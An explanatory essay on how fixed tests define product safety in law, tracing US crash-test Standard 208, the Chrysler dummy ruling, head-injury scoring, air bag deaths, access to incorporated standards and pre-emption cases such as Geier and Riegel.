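# How a standard test comes to define safety in law

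## From a general duty of safety to a fixed test

Most modern product-safety laws combine a broad duty with a narrow test. The duty requires a product, such as a car, a medicine, a toy or a steel pile, to be safe for the people who depend on it. The test determines whether the product legally counts as safe. A tester puts a sample through a fixed procedure, measures the result and compares it with a limit. This gives firms and officials a clear way to check compliance, but the test does not always measure what legislators meant by safety. Regulators developed this arrangement for physical goods, and legislators have recently begun to extend it to artificial intelligence models.

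Crash protection in cars is a clear example of a general duty of safety becoming a fixed test. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the one-sentence purpose clause of *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* begins with reducing deaths and injuries among vehicle occupants, then turns to requirements "in terms of forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies" in test crashes. At its core, the rule limits what the sensors inside a dummy may record when a car hits a rigid wall head-on at a fixed speed. That speed is 30 miles per hour in the frontal test listed in *Compliance Testing & Reporting*, a page from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

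The *test protocol* is the written procedure that specifies what to test, under which conditions, with which instruments, and how to calculate the result. Version 13 of NHTSA's laboratory procedure for Standard 208 is detailed enough to include appendices on how to position the dummies and another on checking the data recorder with a signal generator. The ceiling on the sensor reading is the *pass threshold*, which separates compliance from failure. The reading itself is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm the law is meant to prevent, because testers cannot crash cars with people inside to count the injuries.

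Two further qualities of a good test, repeatability and representativeness, often conflict. *Repeatability* means the same test on the same product gives the same result; between different laboratories, engineers often call it reproducibility. *Representativeness* is how closely test conditions match real use. Driving a car squarely into a rigid wall at a set speed is a fairly repeatable test because so little varies. (An American court once insisted on this kind of exactness for Standard 208.) But drivers also hit trees and other cars, at various angles and speeds, so the conditions a protocol fixes to make a test repeatable may differ from those of real crashes.

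The American rule no longer fits the description "one dummy, one number" exactly. In 2000, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* added new test procedures, injury criteria and dummies, in large part to reduce the injuries that air bags could cause to small women and young children. The extra dummies make the test more representative of the people who ride in cars, but each still sits in a prescribed position in a prescribed crash.

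In everyday talk about "meeting the safety standard", people confuse the harm, the standard and the test. The harm is death in car crashes, which the law exists to prevent. The standard is the required performance, here that the dummy's readings stay under their limits in a crash of a given kind. The test is the crash of a particular car into a wall, which decides compliance. A driver can still die in a car that meets the standard, if the dummy's readings are a poor proxy for the harm or the crash is unusual. A car model can also pass the test while the cars sold fall short of the standard, because the standard covers every car sold and the laboratory tests very few of them.

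### How a test gains legal force

A regulator can write the test into a regulation, as with Standard 208. Another US vehicle standard, on interior impacts, specifies a 6.8-kilogram head form, 165 millimetres across. It strikes the instrument panel at 24 kilometres per hour, or at 19 for certain vehicles with air bags. Anyone can look up these figures in the published code, and the agency has to amend the rule to change them.

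Legislators can also borrow a test from a private body. In *incorporation by reference*, a law makes an outside document binding by naming it, without reproducing its text. The Third Circuit's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), a ruling by a US federal appeals court, describes an example. Philadelphia adopted as its building code the 2018 International Building Code, a model code from a private organisation, the International Code Council. The model code requires steel pipe piles to meet the material requirements in ASTM A252, a document from ASTM International, a non-profit that publishes technical standards for many industries. A252 allows the wall of a pile to be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness, so a pile sold with a half-inch wall must measure at least 0.4375 inches. To find this legal limit, a builder in Philadelphia has to go from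 the city's code to the model code, and from there to A252.

The European Union links law to standards more loosely, through the *presumption of conformity*. EU legislation states the essential safety requirements in general terms. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations to write a *harmonised standard* with the technical detail, and lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. A manufacturer may prove safety some other way, but doing so brings extra requirements. Under the EU's Toy Safety Directive, a maker can assess its own toys if it follows the listed standards in full, but otherwise needs an outside body to examine the design. These extra requirements make following the standard the ordinary way to comply, although it is formally voluntary.

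Standards are also slow to produce. The Commission puts the average time at six years and wants to cut it to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission's October 2026 proposal would also clarify when it may use "common specifications", technical rules that it adopts itself when no suitable standard exists.

Some tests shape products without having legal force. Euro NCAP, a crash-rating body supported by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, gave the Fiat Punto zero stars in 2017, but Fiat could still legally sell the car. Such a rating influences manufacturers through buyers' choices and bad publicity, and the organisation that issues it can make its protocol stricter without a parliament's approval.

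### Who runs the test

How a test becomes legally binding does not determine who runs it or when an official reviews the result. European car regulation relies on *type approval*, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle, based on test evidence, before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer presents a sample and pays for the testing. A technical service (a testing organisation that the authority has designated) runs the tests or watches the manufacturer run them.

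American car regulation relies on *self-certification*. Manufacturers declare that their cars comply and can then sell them without an authority inspecting them first. They don't have to run the official test if they have another sound basis for the declaration. NHTSA later buys cars on the market and checks whether they comply. Its compliance tests include the frontal crash, a side impact at 33 miles per hour, a pole impact at 18 miles per hour, and tests of child seats and motorcycle helmets.

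Medicines go through *pre-market licensing*. The company pays for the clinical trials and usually runs them, and the authority reviews the whole file before deciding whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Officials keep far more judgment than in type approval, where meeting the test threshold nearly guarantees approval. In each of these systems, however, the manufacturer performs or pays for most of the testing before sale, and the public authority mainly checks evidence that others have produced.

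### Who may read a standard that has become law

Incorporation by reference creates law that a private organisation owns and sells. ASTM earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards. To find out what the building code requires, a builder, tenant or journalist may have to buy the standards it cites. ASTM's online reading room lets people read standards incorporated into federal law, though not print or download them, but no equivalent federal rule covers state and local codes, as Tushnet (2024) noted in *For-profit company can republish ASTM standards incorporated by reference into law*, an account of the trial court's decision in the UpCodes case.

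American courts have moved slowly towards open access to standards incorporated into law. In 2013 ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit that had posted hundreds of their standards online. The trial court sided with ASTM in 2017, but the federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back the following year. The trial court then found for the non-profit on the incorporated standards. In 2023 the appeals court agreed, ruling that posting 184 standards that regulators had incorporated into law was *fair use*, the exception in US copyright law for certain socially valuable copying.

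UpCodes posed a harder case because it is a business. It lets anyone with an account read building codes for free and charges for extra tools. In April 2024 it began posting ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium, including A252. ASTM asked for a court order to take them down. The trial court refused, and so did the Third Circuit in April 2026. The appeals judges reasoned that ASTM publishes current best practice, while UpCodes publishes the law. ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards since the 2018 code adopted them, but UpCodes displayed the old versions because those were the ones in force.

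The judges also allowed UpCodes to copy the parts of each standard that ASTM labels non-mandatory. A252 illustrates the reason, since its binding text gives the 12.5 percent rule but the table of minimum thicknesses that a reader would consult is in a non-mandatory appendix.

The court was less sure whether the copying hurt ASTM financially. Free copies can replace paid ones, but ASTM had not shown how much of its income comes from standards that are part of the law, and sales of individual standards fell sharply once newer versions appeared. The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction, so a fuller record could still change the outcome. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the judges mistook the company's stated mission for the real purpose of its copying. The criticism has some force, since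 an engineer who opens A252 on either site probably wants the same thing from it, and the court conceded that the audiences overlap. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that, after decades of decisions, courts had reached no consensus on the larger question behind the fair-use dispute, which is whether a standard keeps its copyright at all once it becomes law.

Public.Resource.Org pursued the same campaign in Europe, where it and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Fortuna (2024) reported at once on the threat to the standards bodies' income. The Court based its judgment on the EU's rules about access to documents and did not decide whether copyright in such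 standards survives.

Both sides have since relied on that gap. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the three European standards organisations, embraced "free readability" while insisting on their copyright. The EU's Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026) published highlights of a March 2026 hearing at which the Commission's head of standards policy interpreted the Court's ruling as requiring standards to be public, free and accessible. The October 2026 proposal would make free access a legal requirement, through dedicated online repositories. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) explains that the proposal would replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standards, whose problems include uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it. Free access to a finished standard also does little to help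 people follow its drafting, a concern behind the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Why legislators choose tests

Despite these problems, fixed tests have advantages over a general ban on unsafe products that officials and courts apply case by case. Tests treat like cases alike, so two manufacturers with the same reading get the same result, whichever inspector they have. A fixed number also gives firms fair warning of what the law requires, and they can design to it years before production starts, though paywalled standards put that warning at risk. It narrows official discretion too. An inspector reading an instrument has less room to favour a persuasive or generous company than one judging whether a car is "reasonably safe", and a court can check the reading. Borrowing a private standard also brings in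 expert knowledge at little public expense.

These are good reasons, but they mostly support making a test repeatable. A test could be fair, predictable and hard to manipulate and still measure the wrong thing.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied this problem for much of two decades as *performance-based regulation*, in which a rule states the result a firm must achieve and leaves the means to the firm. The alternative is a design standard, which prescribes the means, such as a kind of belt or a thickness of steel. The argument for performance standards is that they are flexible. A firm that finds a cheaper or better way to protect the crash-test dummy may use it, and the regulator need not know the best engineering in advance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, concludes that well-crafted performance standards are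 often more effective and efficient for this reason. *Performance-Based Regulation*, an earlier paper by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, drew on a workshop about several regulatory agencies' experience and treated performance standards more cautiously, as one tool whose success depends on the conditions of its use.

Coglianese's later work examines how firms use the freedom that performance standards give them. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his essay in The Regulatory Review, describes two abuses. A firm may use its flexibility to evade the rule, as Volkswagen did with American emissions limits for seven years. Or it may teach to the test, complying with the letter of the law at the expense of its purpose. An older piece in the same publication, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), describes how New Zealand building rules that required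 sound, dry buildings but left the methods open contributed to a crisis of leaking and rotting homes. Since Volkswagen faced a precise test, while New Zealand's builders had a broad goal and too little checking of whether they had met it, neither tightening nor loosening the standard is a cure in itself.

Despite these problems, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) does not reject performance standards. Coglianese asks regulators to compare them with the alternatives as each would work in practice, including enforcement. Design standards are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a seat belt is there, but a rule that requires seat belts gives nobody a reason to invent the air bag, which a performance standard would. A performance standard is worth the risk where the measured result still tracks safety across all the designs firms might try, including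 ones nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote the protocol.

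## Repeatability: why a court demanded an exact crash test

Congress chose performance standards for cars in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Every standard had to be practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety, and be "stated in objective terms". A House committee explained that the last condition meant that measurement, rather than anyone's subjective judgment, should determine whether a car complies. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the crash test in Standard 208 because it did not meet that condition.

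### An exact limit on an inexact dummy

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a rule about installing seat belts, but most people at the time didn't fasten them. About 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5 percent used lap and shoulder belts together. In 1970 NHTSA rewrote the standard to require *passive* protection, meaning a device that works without the occupant doing anything. All new cars were to have complete passive protection by August 1975. The manufacturers said only an air bag could meet the new limits, and the court found nothing in the record to contradict them.

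To show compliance, a manufacturer would crash a car into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, head-on and at an angle, strike another car from the side and roll another over. Instruments in the dummies measured the deceleration of the head and chest and the load on the upper legs. The chest could not decelerate at more than 60 g (sixty times the acceleration of gravity), except for very brief peaks. The load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds. For the head, NHTSA set a maximum of 1,000 on a "severity index", a score that combined the strength and duration of the deceleration.

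These limits were exact, but the description of the dummy was not. NHTSA had taken it from Recommended Practice J963, a Society of Automotive Engineers document. In May 1971, the society's own dummy subcommittee said that J963 described a research tool in general terms and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA did not claim otherwise, but called the J963 dummy the best available and promised fuller specifications later.

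### The argument in *Chrysler*

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of car importers asked the court to review the standard. They lost on most of the large questions. The judges held that NHTSA could require technology that did not yet exist, and that it could prefer air bags to belts. But the manufacturers won on the dummy, by an argument with five steps:

1. The Act makes each manufacturer responsible for its cars' compliance, with fines of up to $1,000 per car and $400,000 in all.
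2. A manufacturer can carry that responsibility only if its own test gives the same result as NHTSA's later test.
3. The word "objective" must therefore cover the test procedure and the test device, as well as the limit.
4. The dummy in Standard 208 could vary enough to change the readings.
5. The requirement to use that dummy is therefore invalid, and NHTSA cannot enforce limits that depend on it.

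For the third step, the judges defined a test as objective if it can give identical results under exactly the same conditions, if a rational procedure can demonstrate the result decisively, and if instrument readings rather than human opinions determine compliance. They took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that had criticised the dummy while NHTSA was drafting the rule but was defending the standard by the time of the case.

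The fourth step rested on three faults in J963, the dummy specification. It allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck affects the forces on the head. Its chest requirements were so loose that two dummies could both meet them and still record very different peak decelerations. It described the head as similar in shape to a human one, with a pliable covering, but didn't say how thick the covering should be. The Center had warned that anyone who wanted such a dummy would have to hire an engineer to finish designing it.

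NHTSA had assured manufacturers that it would not treat a car as non-compliant for failing the agency's test if the car had passed the manufacturer's own properly conducted test and NHTSA concluded, after an investigation, that the dummies had caused the difference. The Sixth Circuit called this assurance "illusory" because it depended on as many as three official judgments, while the Act called for a measurement. The court therefore rejected official discretion even though, in this case, it could only have helped the manufacturers.

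The Center for Auto Safety argued that striking down a safety standard because of its dummy would let the tail wag the dog. The judges disagreed. They considered the injury criteria and test procedures the "dog", and the hardware, which each manufacturer could choose, the tail. The test procedures were central because the rule was a performance standard. A rule that says "keep the dummy's chest below 60 g" has little content without a defined dummy, whereas one that simply said "install an air bag" could have stood despite a bad dummy.

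The manufacturers had also argued that the dummy predicted human injury poorly. The judges declined to decide this, since they had already rejected the dummy on other grounds. The ruling required different dummies to give consistent results, and left open whether those results predict human injury. That question fit naturally under the Act's requirement that a standard meet the need for safety. But the judges treated that requirement mainly as a dispute over whether air bags or belts protect people better, and left the choice to NHTSA.

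The court struck out the paragraph prescribing the dummy and told NHTSA to write specifications that would give comparable results in different laboratories. It also postponed the passive-restraint deadline until a reasonable time after NHTSA had done so.

### Judge Miller's dissent

Judge William Miller agreed with his colleagues on everything except the dummy and its consequences. He began with the text of the Act, which lists "motor vehicle safety standards" separately from methods of testing compliance with them and requires only the standards to be objective. He read the injury limits as the standard and the dummy as a tool for checking it, and took "objective" to mean measurable, as a limit of 60 g is.

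Miller therefore thought NHTSA did not need a finished dummy when it issued the rule, as long as it published the full specification a reasonable time before the rule took effect. Meanwhile, it could make the industry help develop the dummy, as the majority allowed it to make the industry develop the air bag. He thought that demanding a perfected test for a device engineers were still inventing put "the cart before the horse". He expected the ruling to indefinitely delay something that promised to save many lives.

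Miller also thought the majority was inconsistent. The Act calls for performance standards, yet the majority let NHTSA fix every detail of the dummy's design because the dummy was only a test instrument. Miller saw no reason to treat the dummy as separate from the standard for that purpose but as part of it when judging objectivity. He added that the rollover test would fail the majority's definition of objectivity, since an observer checks by eye whether any part of the dummy has left the car. The majority answered in a footnote that simple observation is objective if it leaves no room for disagreement, a sensible position that nevertheless loosens its demand for instrument readings.

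Miller's separation of standard and test is hard to maintain for this rule, because a 60 g limit on chest acceleration means little until the dummy's chest is specified. The same car could pass with one dummy and fail with another, even if both dummies met J963. His point about timing is stronger, because the deadline for complete passive protection was more than two years away and NHTSA was already sponsoring work on better dummies. The majority replied that a manufacturer cannot develop an effective restraint without a reliable device to test it on. Under Miller's approach, firms might spend years designing for a dummy that NHTSA then changes. The majority's approach delays protection for the public until a reliable dummy is ready.

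### What remained of the standard

The Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973) concerned the *ignition interlock*, which stops a car from starting until the people in front have fastened their belts. Ford and other manufacturers had requested it as an alternative to air bags. NHTSA had also required the belts for the driver and right front passenger to keep a dummy's readings within the injury limits, but both sides accepted that this requirement was invalid under *Chrysler*. Ford wanted the whole interlock rule sent back to NHTSA. The court kept the interlock and held that the belts had to meet an older rule, Standard 209, instead.

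Standard 209 gave the law a repeatable test of the seat belt. It covered the webbing's width, breaking strength and stretch, whether its colour ran, and how well it resisted micro-organisms. For the time being, though, the law had no valid test of what happened to the person wearing the belt.

*Review of Four Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Joksch and Reidy, 1977), a study written for NHTSA, reports that the interlock lasted only until October 1974, when public hostility led to its repeal. The study found that no manufacturer had yet met the requirements for complete passive protection. General Motors had sold fewer than 10,000 cars with air bags, and Volkswagen fewer than 30,000 with automatic belts. The dummy ruling was only one cause of the delay, because the government also kept postponing its deadlines and reopened the question in 1976. Requirements for automatic protection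 began to take effect in the late 1980s.

NHTSA solved the dummy problem with detailed drawings, which it had said before the *Chrysler* ruling could legally "freeze" the design. Part 572 of the federal regulations is now devoted to test dummies and specifies them with engineering drawings and calibration tests. Standard 208 refers to each dummy by its place in Part 572, so a laboratory no longer has to decide how stiff the dummy's neck should be.

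### From a sensor reading to a score

A defined dummy gives repeatable readings, but a regulator still has to turn them into a verdict. For the head, NHTSA revised its calculation in 1972, and the standard came to use the *Head Injury Criterion*, or HIC:

HIC = the maximum, over all t₁ and t₂, of (t₂ − t₁) × (mean acceleration from t₁ to t₂)^2.5

Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of a time window, in seconds, and the acceleration of the dummy's head is in g. A computer tries every window up to a maximum length, which for many years was 36 milliseconds, and keeps the highest score. The limit for that score was 1,000.

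If the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 30 milliseconds, the score is 0.030 × 60^2.5, or about 837, and the car passes. At 65 g the score is about 1,022, and the car fails. Because of the exponent, an 8 percent rise in acceleration raises the score by 22 percent, whereas an 8 percent longer pulse would raise it by only 8 percent. The faults in *Chrysler* therefore mattered, because a neck that changed the head's acceleration by a few g could determine whether a manufacturer was allowed to sell the car.

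In 2000 NHTSA shortened the maximum window to 15 milliseconds and lowered the limit to 700 for the average-sized male dummy, as the manufacturers' association had recommended. The change did not simply make the test stricter or more lenient, as three idealised pulses show:

| Constant acceleration of the head | Windows up to 36 ms, limit 1,000 | Windows up to 15 ms, limit 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 g for 30 ms | 837 (pass) | 418 (pass) |
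| 65 g for 30 ms | 1,022 (fail) | 511 (pass) |
| 90 g for 10 ms | 768 (pass) | 768 (fail) |

Real pulses rise and fall, so the difference between the limits for long pulses is smaller than these flat examples suggest. NHTSA considered the two limits about equally strict for long pulses, and the new one stricter for pulses under about 25 milliseconds. It wanted the extra strictness for impacts involving children and small adults.

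The arithmetic is repeatable, but the evidence behind the limit is much rougher. According to NHTSA, the data underlying HIC came from elderly adults, and the agency cited experiments on skull fracture in cadavers. There were no comparable data for children. When engineers scaled the adult limit to a six-year-old's size and tissue strength, they got 723, which would have implied that a child's head tolerates more than an adult's. NHTSA thought it prudent to use 700 instead. That was reasonable, but in choosing the number the regulator used the kind of human judgment about injury that an objective test is supposed to keep out of the later verdict on a particular car.

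### Air bags and the unbelted dummy

By the 1990s Standard 208 required cars to pass barrier crash tests at speeds up to 30 miles per hour, with both belted and unbelted dummies. The dummies represented an average-sized man weighing 78 kilograms. In 1991 Congress required all new cars and light trucks to have air bags, a rule that took full effect towards the end of the decade.

In a crash, an unbelted person keeps moving forward at up to the car's original speed, so the airbag has to fill before they reach the steering wheel or dashboard. Its force is greatest as it begins to inflate. A person seated well back reaches the bag once it is full, but the bursting cover and then the expanding fabric can hit anyone already against it. Infants in rear-facing seats had their heads close to the passenger bag from the start. Older children, nearly all of them unbelted or badly belted, slid towards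 it when the driver braked before the impact.

As a result, air bags killed people in low-speed crashes that they would probably have survived without one. By mid-November 1996, NHTSA had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger air bag killed a child. Three months later, its count of deaths was 38 children, 21 drivers and two adult passengers. Ten of the drivers were no taller than five feet two inches (157 centimetres). By April 2000, NHTSA had confirmed 158 deaths (92 children, 60 drivers and six adult passengers) and was investigating 38 more.

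Over roughly the same period, from 1986 to March 2000, air bags saved an estimated 5,303 people, 72 percent of them unbelted. NHTSA confirmed the deaths case by case, but estimated the lives saved by comparing death rates in cars with and without air bags. The balance was much less favourable on the passenger side, where air bags saved about 807 front passengers and killed 98, or roughly one for every eight saved.

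Manufacturers and NHTSA disagreed sharply over whether the test had caused these deaths. The manufacturers argued that protecting an unbelted man at 30 miles per hour took a very fast bag. NHTSA accepted in 1997 that it might, and that many existing models would fail the test if their makers substantially weakened the bags. But it pointed out that the standard did not require the same force in a slow crash, or with a child against the dashboard. Manufacturers could have used inflators with two levels of force, or sensors that detect a small or badly positioned occupant. NHTSA had mentioned both ideas in its 1984 rule.

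Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further and said that some manufacturers, such as Honda, had designed air bag systems that never killed anyone. If so, the test cannot have forced manufacturers to use dangerous designs. But NHTSA's review of the deaths found a general problem, not one confined to a few models. Most plausibly, the test favored powerful air bags and did nothing to discourage the harm their force caused. It had no child dummy, no small adult dummy and no dummy close to the bag, so a manufacturer could pass every time with a simple, powerful, single-level inflator.

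### A more repeatable test that measured less

In March 1997 NHTSA gave manufacturers a temporary alternative to the unbelted barrier crash. In this *sled test*, a laboratory mounts all or part of a car on a sled and slows it from 30 miles per hour without hitting anything. The deceleration follows the same 125-millisecond curve for every model, and the air bag fires at a fixed time. Manufacturers could run many more sled tests than crash tests in the same period, so they could redesign their air bags sooner.

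The sled test removed much of the variation between crashes, but it also left out much of what makes one car safer than another, including how the front of the car crumples, whether the steering column absorbs energy, whether the car's own sensor fires the bag in time, and what happens in an angled impact. NHTSA found that a car could meet the existing injury limits without an air bag under the curve that the manufacturers first proposed. The manufacturers then offered a harsher curve, and one car still passed without a bag. NHTSA then added limits on neck injury, which cars could not meet unless the bag deployed. It later estimated that the final version of the test was about as severe as a barrier crash at 22 miles per hour.

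NHTSA knew that switching to weaker airbags might lead to more deaths than it prevented, because they would protect unbelted adults less well in fast crashes. It accepted the risk because young children depend on others for their safety, whereas adults can fasten their own belts, and because airbags might lose public support altogether if they kept killing children.

Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 air bag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models. Part of the fall came from changes in behaviour. Between 1995 and 1999, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back of cars with passenger air bags rose from about 70 to about 90 percent. The data suggested that the redesigned bags protected people in frontal crashes as well as the earlier ones had, though NHTSA called this finding preliminary.

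### The family of dummies

In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to improve protection for occupants of different sizes while minimising the danger from air bags. The resulting rule, issued in May 2000, restored the barrier crash test with unbelted dummies. It also added dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six.

The new tests targeted the situations in which air bags had killed people. For the passenger side, a manufacturer could show that the bag switched off when a child dummy was in a child seat or was sitting, kneeling, standing or lying on the passenger seat. Or it could place a child dummy against the instrument panel, fire the bag and show that the readings stayed within the injury limits. For the driver's side, the laboratory put the small female dummy against the steering wheel and fired the bag. NHTSA estimated that these technologies, if completely reliable,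 could have prevented 95 percent of the known air bag deaths in low-speed crashes. It expected air bags to save more than 3,200 lives a year once every light vehicle had them.

The hardest decision was the speed of the unbelted crash test. Consumer groups wanted 30 miles per hour and manufacturers wanted 25. A car has 44 percent more kinetic energy at the higher speed. Manufacturers said the higher speed could force them to make air bags more powerful again, but NHTSA's own crash tests suggested that the vast majority of current models would already pass at 30 with the average-sized male dummy. NHTSA still chose 25 as an interim measure, because manufacturers had so many other new tests to meet and it did not want to put children and small adults at risk again. For belted average-sized male dummies, it raised the speed from 30 to 35 in a later phase.

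Public Citizen's *White House Caves in to Auto Industry on Air Bag Standard* said that, by the government's own estimates, the lower test speed would mean 200 to 400 more deaths a year. This was close to NHTSA's figure, which assumed the worst case, that manufacturers would weaken their bags until they only just passed the test. On that assumption, bags designed for 30 miles per hour would save 229 or 394 more lives, depending on the method, but cause 1,345 more serious injuries. If manufacturers kept their bags as powerful as they were, the difference would be small or nil.

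The need for an objective procedure also limited what the rule covered. NHTSA had proposed testing air bags on rough roads, but the procedure proved impractical, and the agency doubted that a dummy would move as a person does on a bumpy surface. It also considered requiring air bags to switch off within a minute of losing power, to protect rescue workers. It dropped the idea partly because an objective test might have made the air bag system less reliable, and partly because most cars already met the target. The agency also had no suitable dummy to represent children aged seven to twelve in tests of these systems.

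Even the new dummies, which were built for crashes, lacked the flexibility and weight distribution that some sensors use to recognise a person. NHTSA therefore let manufacturers use real children and adults to test the feature that switches off the air bag, in a stationary car with no risk of the bag firing. In the crash test, an air bag might not fire for a dummy if the car's sensors recognised only humans, so manufacturers of such cars had to give NHTSA a way to override the system.

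Placing a dummy right next to an air bag also made its exact position critical, and the arguments over repeatability that began with *Chrysler* continued over smaller details. In petitions that NHTSA answered in December 2001, Toyota complained that the female dummy's chin could catch on the rim of the steering wheel and produce artificially high neck readings. NHTSA revised the positioning instructions then and again in November 2003, and the second revision brought seven more petitions. Maserati said that a new definition of one reference plane might move a dummy by 50 millimetres, with unknown effects on compliance. In January 2004 NHTSA let manufacturers keep using the old instructions until the end of August, though none had supplied test data comparing the two positions.

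Some of the remaining requests concerned the small female dummy's left foot. The manufacturers' alliance wanted NHTSA to specify the material of any spacer blocks placed under it, so that every laboratory would get the same result. Honda and Ferrari asked permission to put the foot on the car's footrest, as a real driver might.

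## Does passing the test make a product safe in law?

A manufacturer whose car passes every test in Standard 208 may sell it, but someone injured in that car may still be able to sue. Passing a required test can have three legal effects. It can give *permission* to sell the product. It can serve as *evidence* that the manufacturer took reasonable care, which a jury may weigh and then reject. And it can give *immunity*, in which case a court dismisses an injured person's claim without considering whether the product was safe enough. A test completely defines safety in law only where passing it has all three effects, which is rare.

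In the US, people injured by a product usually sue under state *tort* law, mostly judge-made rules (*common law*) on compensation for harm. Immunity from these suits comes mainly from *pre-emption*, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. A state can also choose to accept compliance as a defence under its own law, but pre-emption applies whatever the state would prefer. It "nullifies otherwise operational state law", according to the Restatement of Torts, a legal reference work quoted by Barney (2005).

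### Cars

Two clauses of the 1966 Act are in tension. One bars states from keeping a vehicle safety standard that differs from the federal standard on the same aspect of performance. The other, a *saving clause*, preserves the right to sue. As worded in the U.S. Code, it provides that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", which on its face rules out immunity for those who comply.

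The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless barred a claim about a missing air bag in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2000). Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree, although she had fastened her belts. She argued that Honda should have fitted a driver's-side air bag. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the saving clause only stops a manufacturer from arguing that compliance automatically protects it. The clause does not preserve a claim that would defeat the purpose of a federal standard, and they thought hers would.

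They found that purpose in the history of the 1984 version of Standard 208. At first it required passive protection in only 10 percent of each manufacturer's new cars, rising to all of them after September 1989, and manufacturers could choose air bags, automatic belts or something else. The Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, wanted a mixture of devices because it feared a backlash like the one against the ignition interlock, worried about the cost of air bags and their danger to children, and hoped to learn which devices worked best. A state-law duty to put an air bag in every such car would have removed both the choice and the gradual introduction.

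Geier and the four dissenters saw the rule as a minimum, so more air bags, sooner, could only help. The rule set no upper limit on air bags and counted each car that had one as 1.5 cars towards the quota. The majority replied that an upper limit would have been pointless, because a few years earlier manufacturers had planned to use cheaper automatic belts in more than 99 percent of cars. That is a fair account of what the department expected, but it makes an injured driver's rights depend on a regulator's plans for the whole car market.

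In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a similar claim over a seat belt. Thanh Williamson, who wore only a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, died when another vehicle hit the family's 1993 minivan head-on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson, who wore lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The 1989 version of Standard 208 let Mazda install either kind of belt in the aisle seat, but this time the justices found that the choice was not an important aim of the rule. The department thought shoulder belts were safer and expected people to accept them. It had left them optional in those seats mainly because of the cost. The family could therefore sue, though it still had to prove its case.

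Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but not the method. Standard 208 gave manufacturers a choice in both cases, and the only difference he could find was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He would have applied the saving clause instead. His criticism is strong because a manufacturer can meet the standard exactly and still have to search through twenty-year-old rulemaking documents to learn whether it has immunity.

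### Medical devices and medicines

In 1976 Congress wrote a broader clause for medical devices, which bars states from imposing any safety "requirement" that differs from, or adds to, the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this clause to a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his and limited the pressure to eight atmospheres, but his doctor inflated it to ten. A jury might have blamed the doctor, but the justices held, eight to one, that federal law barred Riegel's claims about the catheter's design and label.

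The catheter had *premarket approval* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices in the US. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this approval, and approves a device only if it finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The manufacturer then needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing or label that would affect safety. A verdict that the catheter should have been different would therefore add a state requirement to the federal one.

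Most devices don't get this immunity, which depends on how closely the FDA has reviewed the device. The FDA can clear a new device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared as equivalent, because the FDA had checked its similarity to an older product rather than its safety.

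Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, thought the majority had read a consumer protection law in a way that harmed consumers. Congress passed the law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, was linked to deaths and serious infections. The law gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace the state claims they would lose under the majority's reading. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted much of this history but thought the word "requirement" covered those claims.

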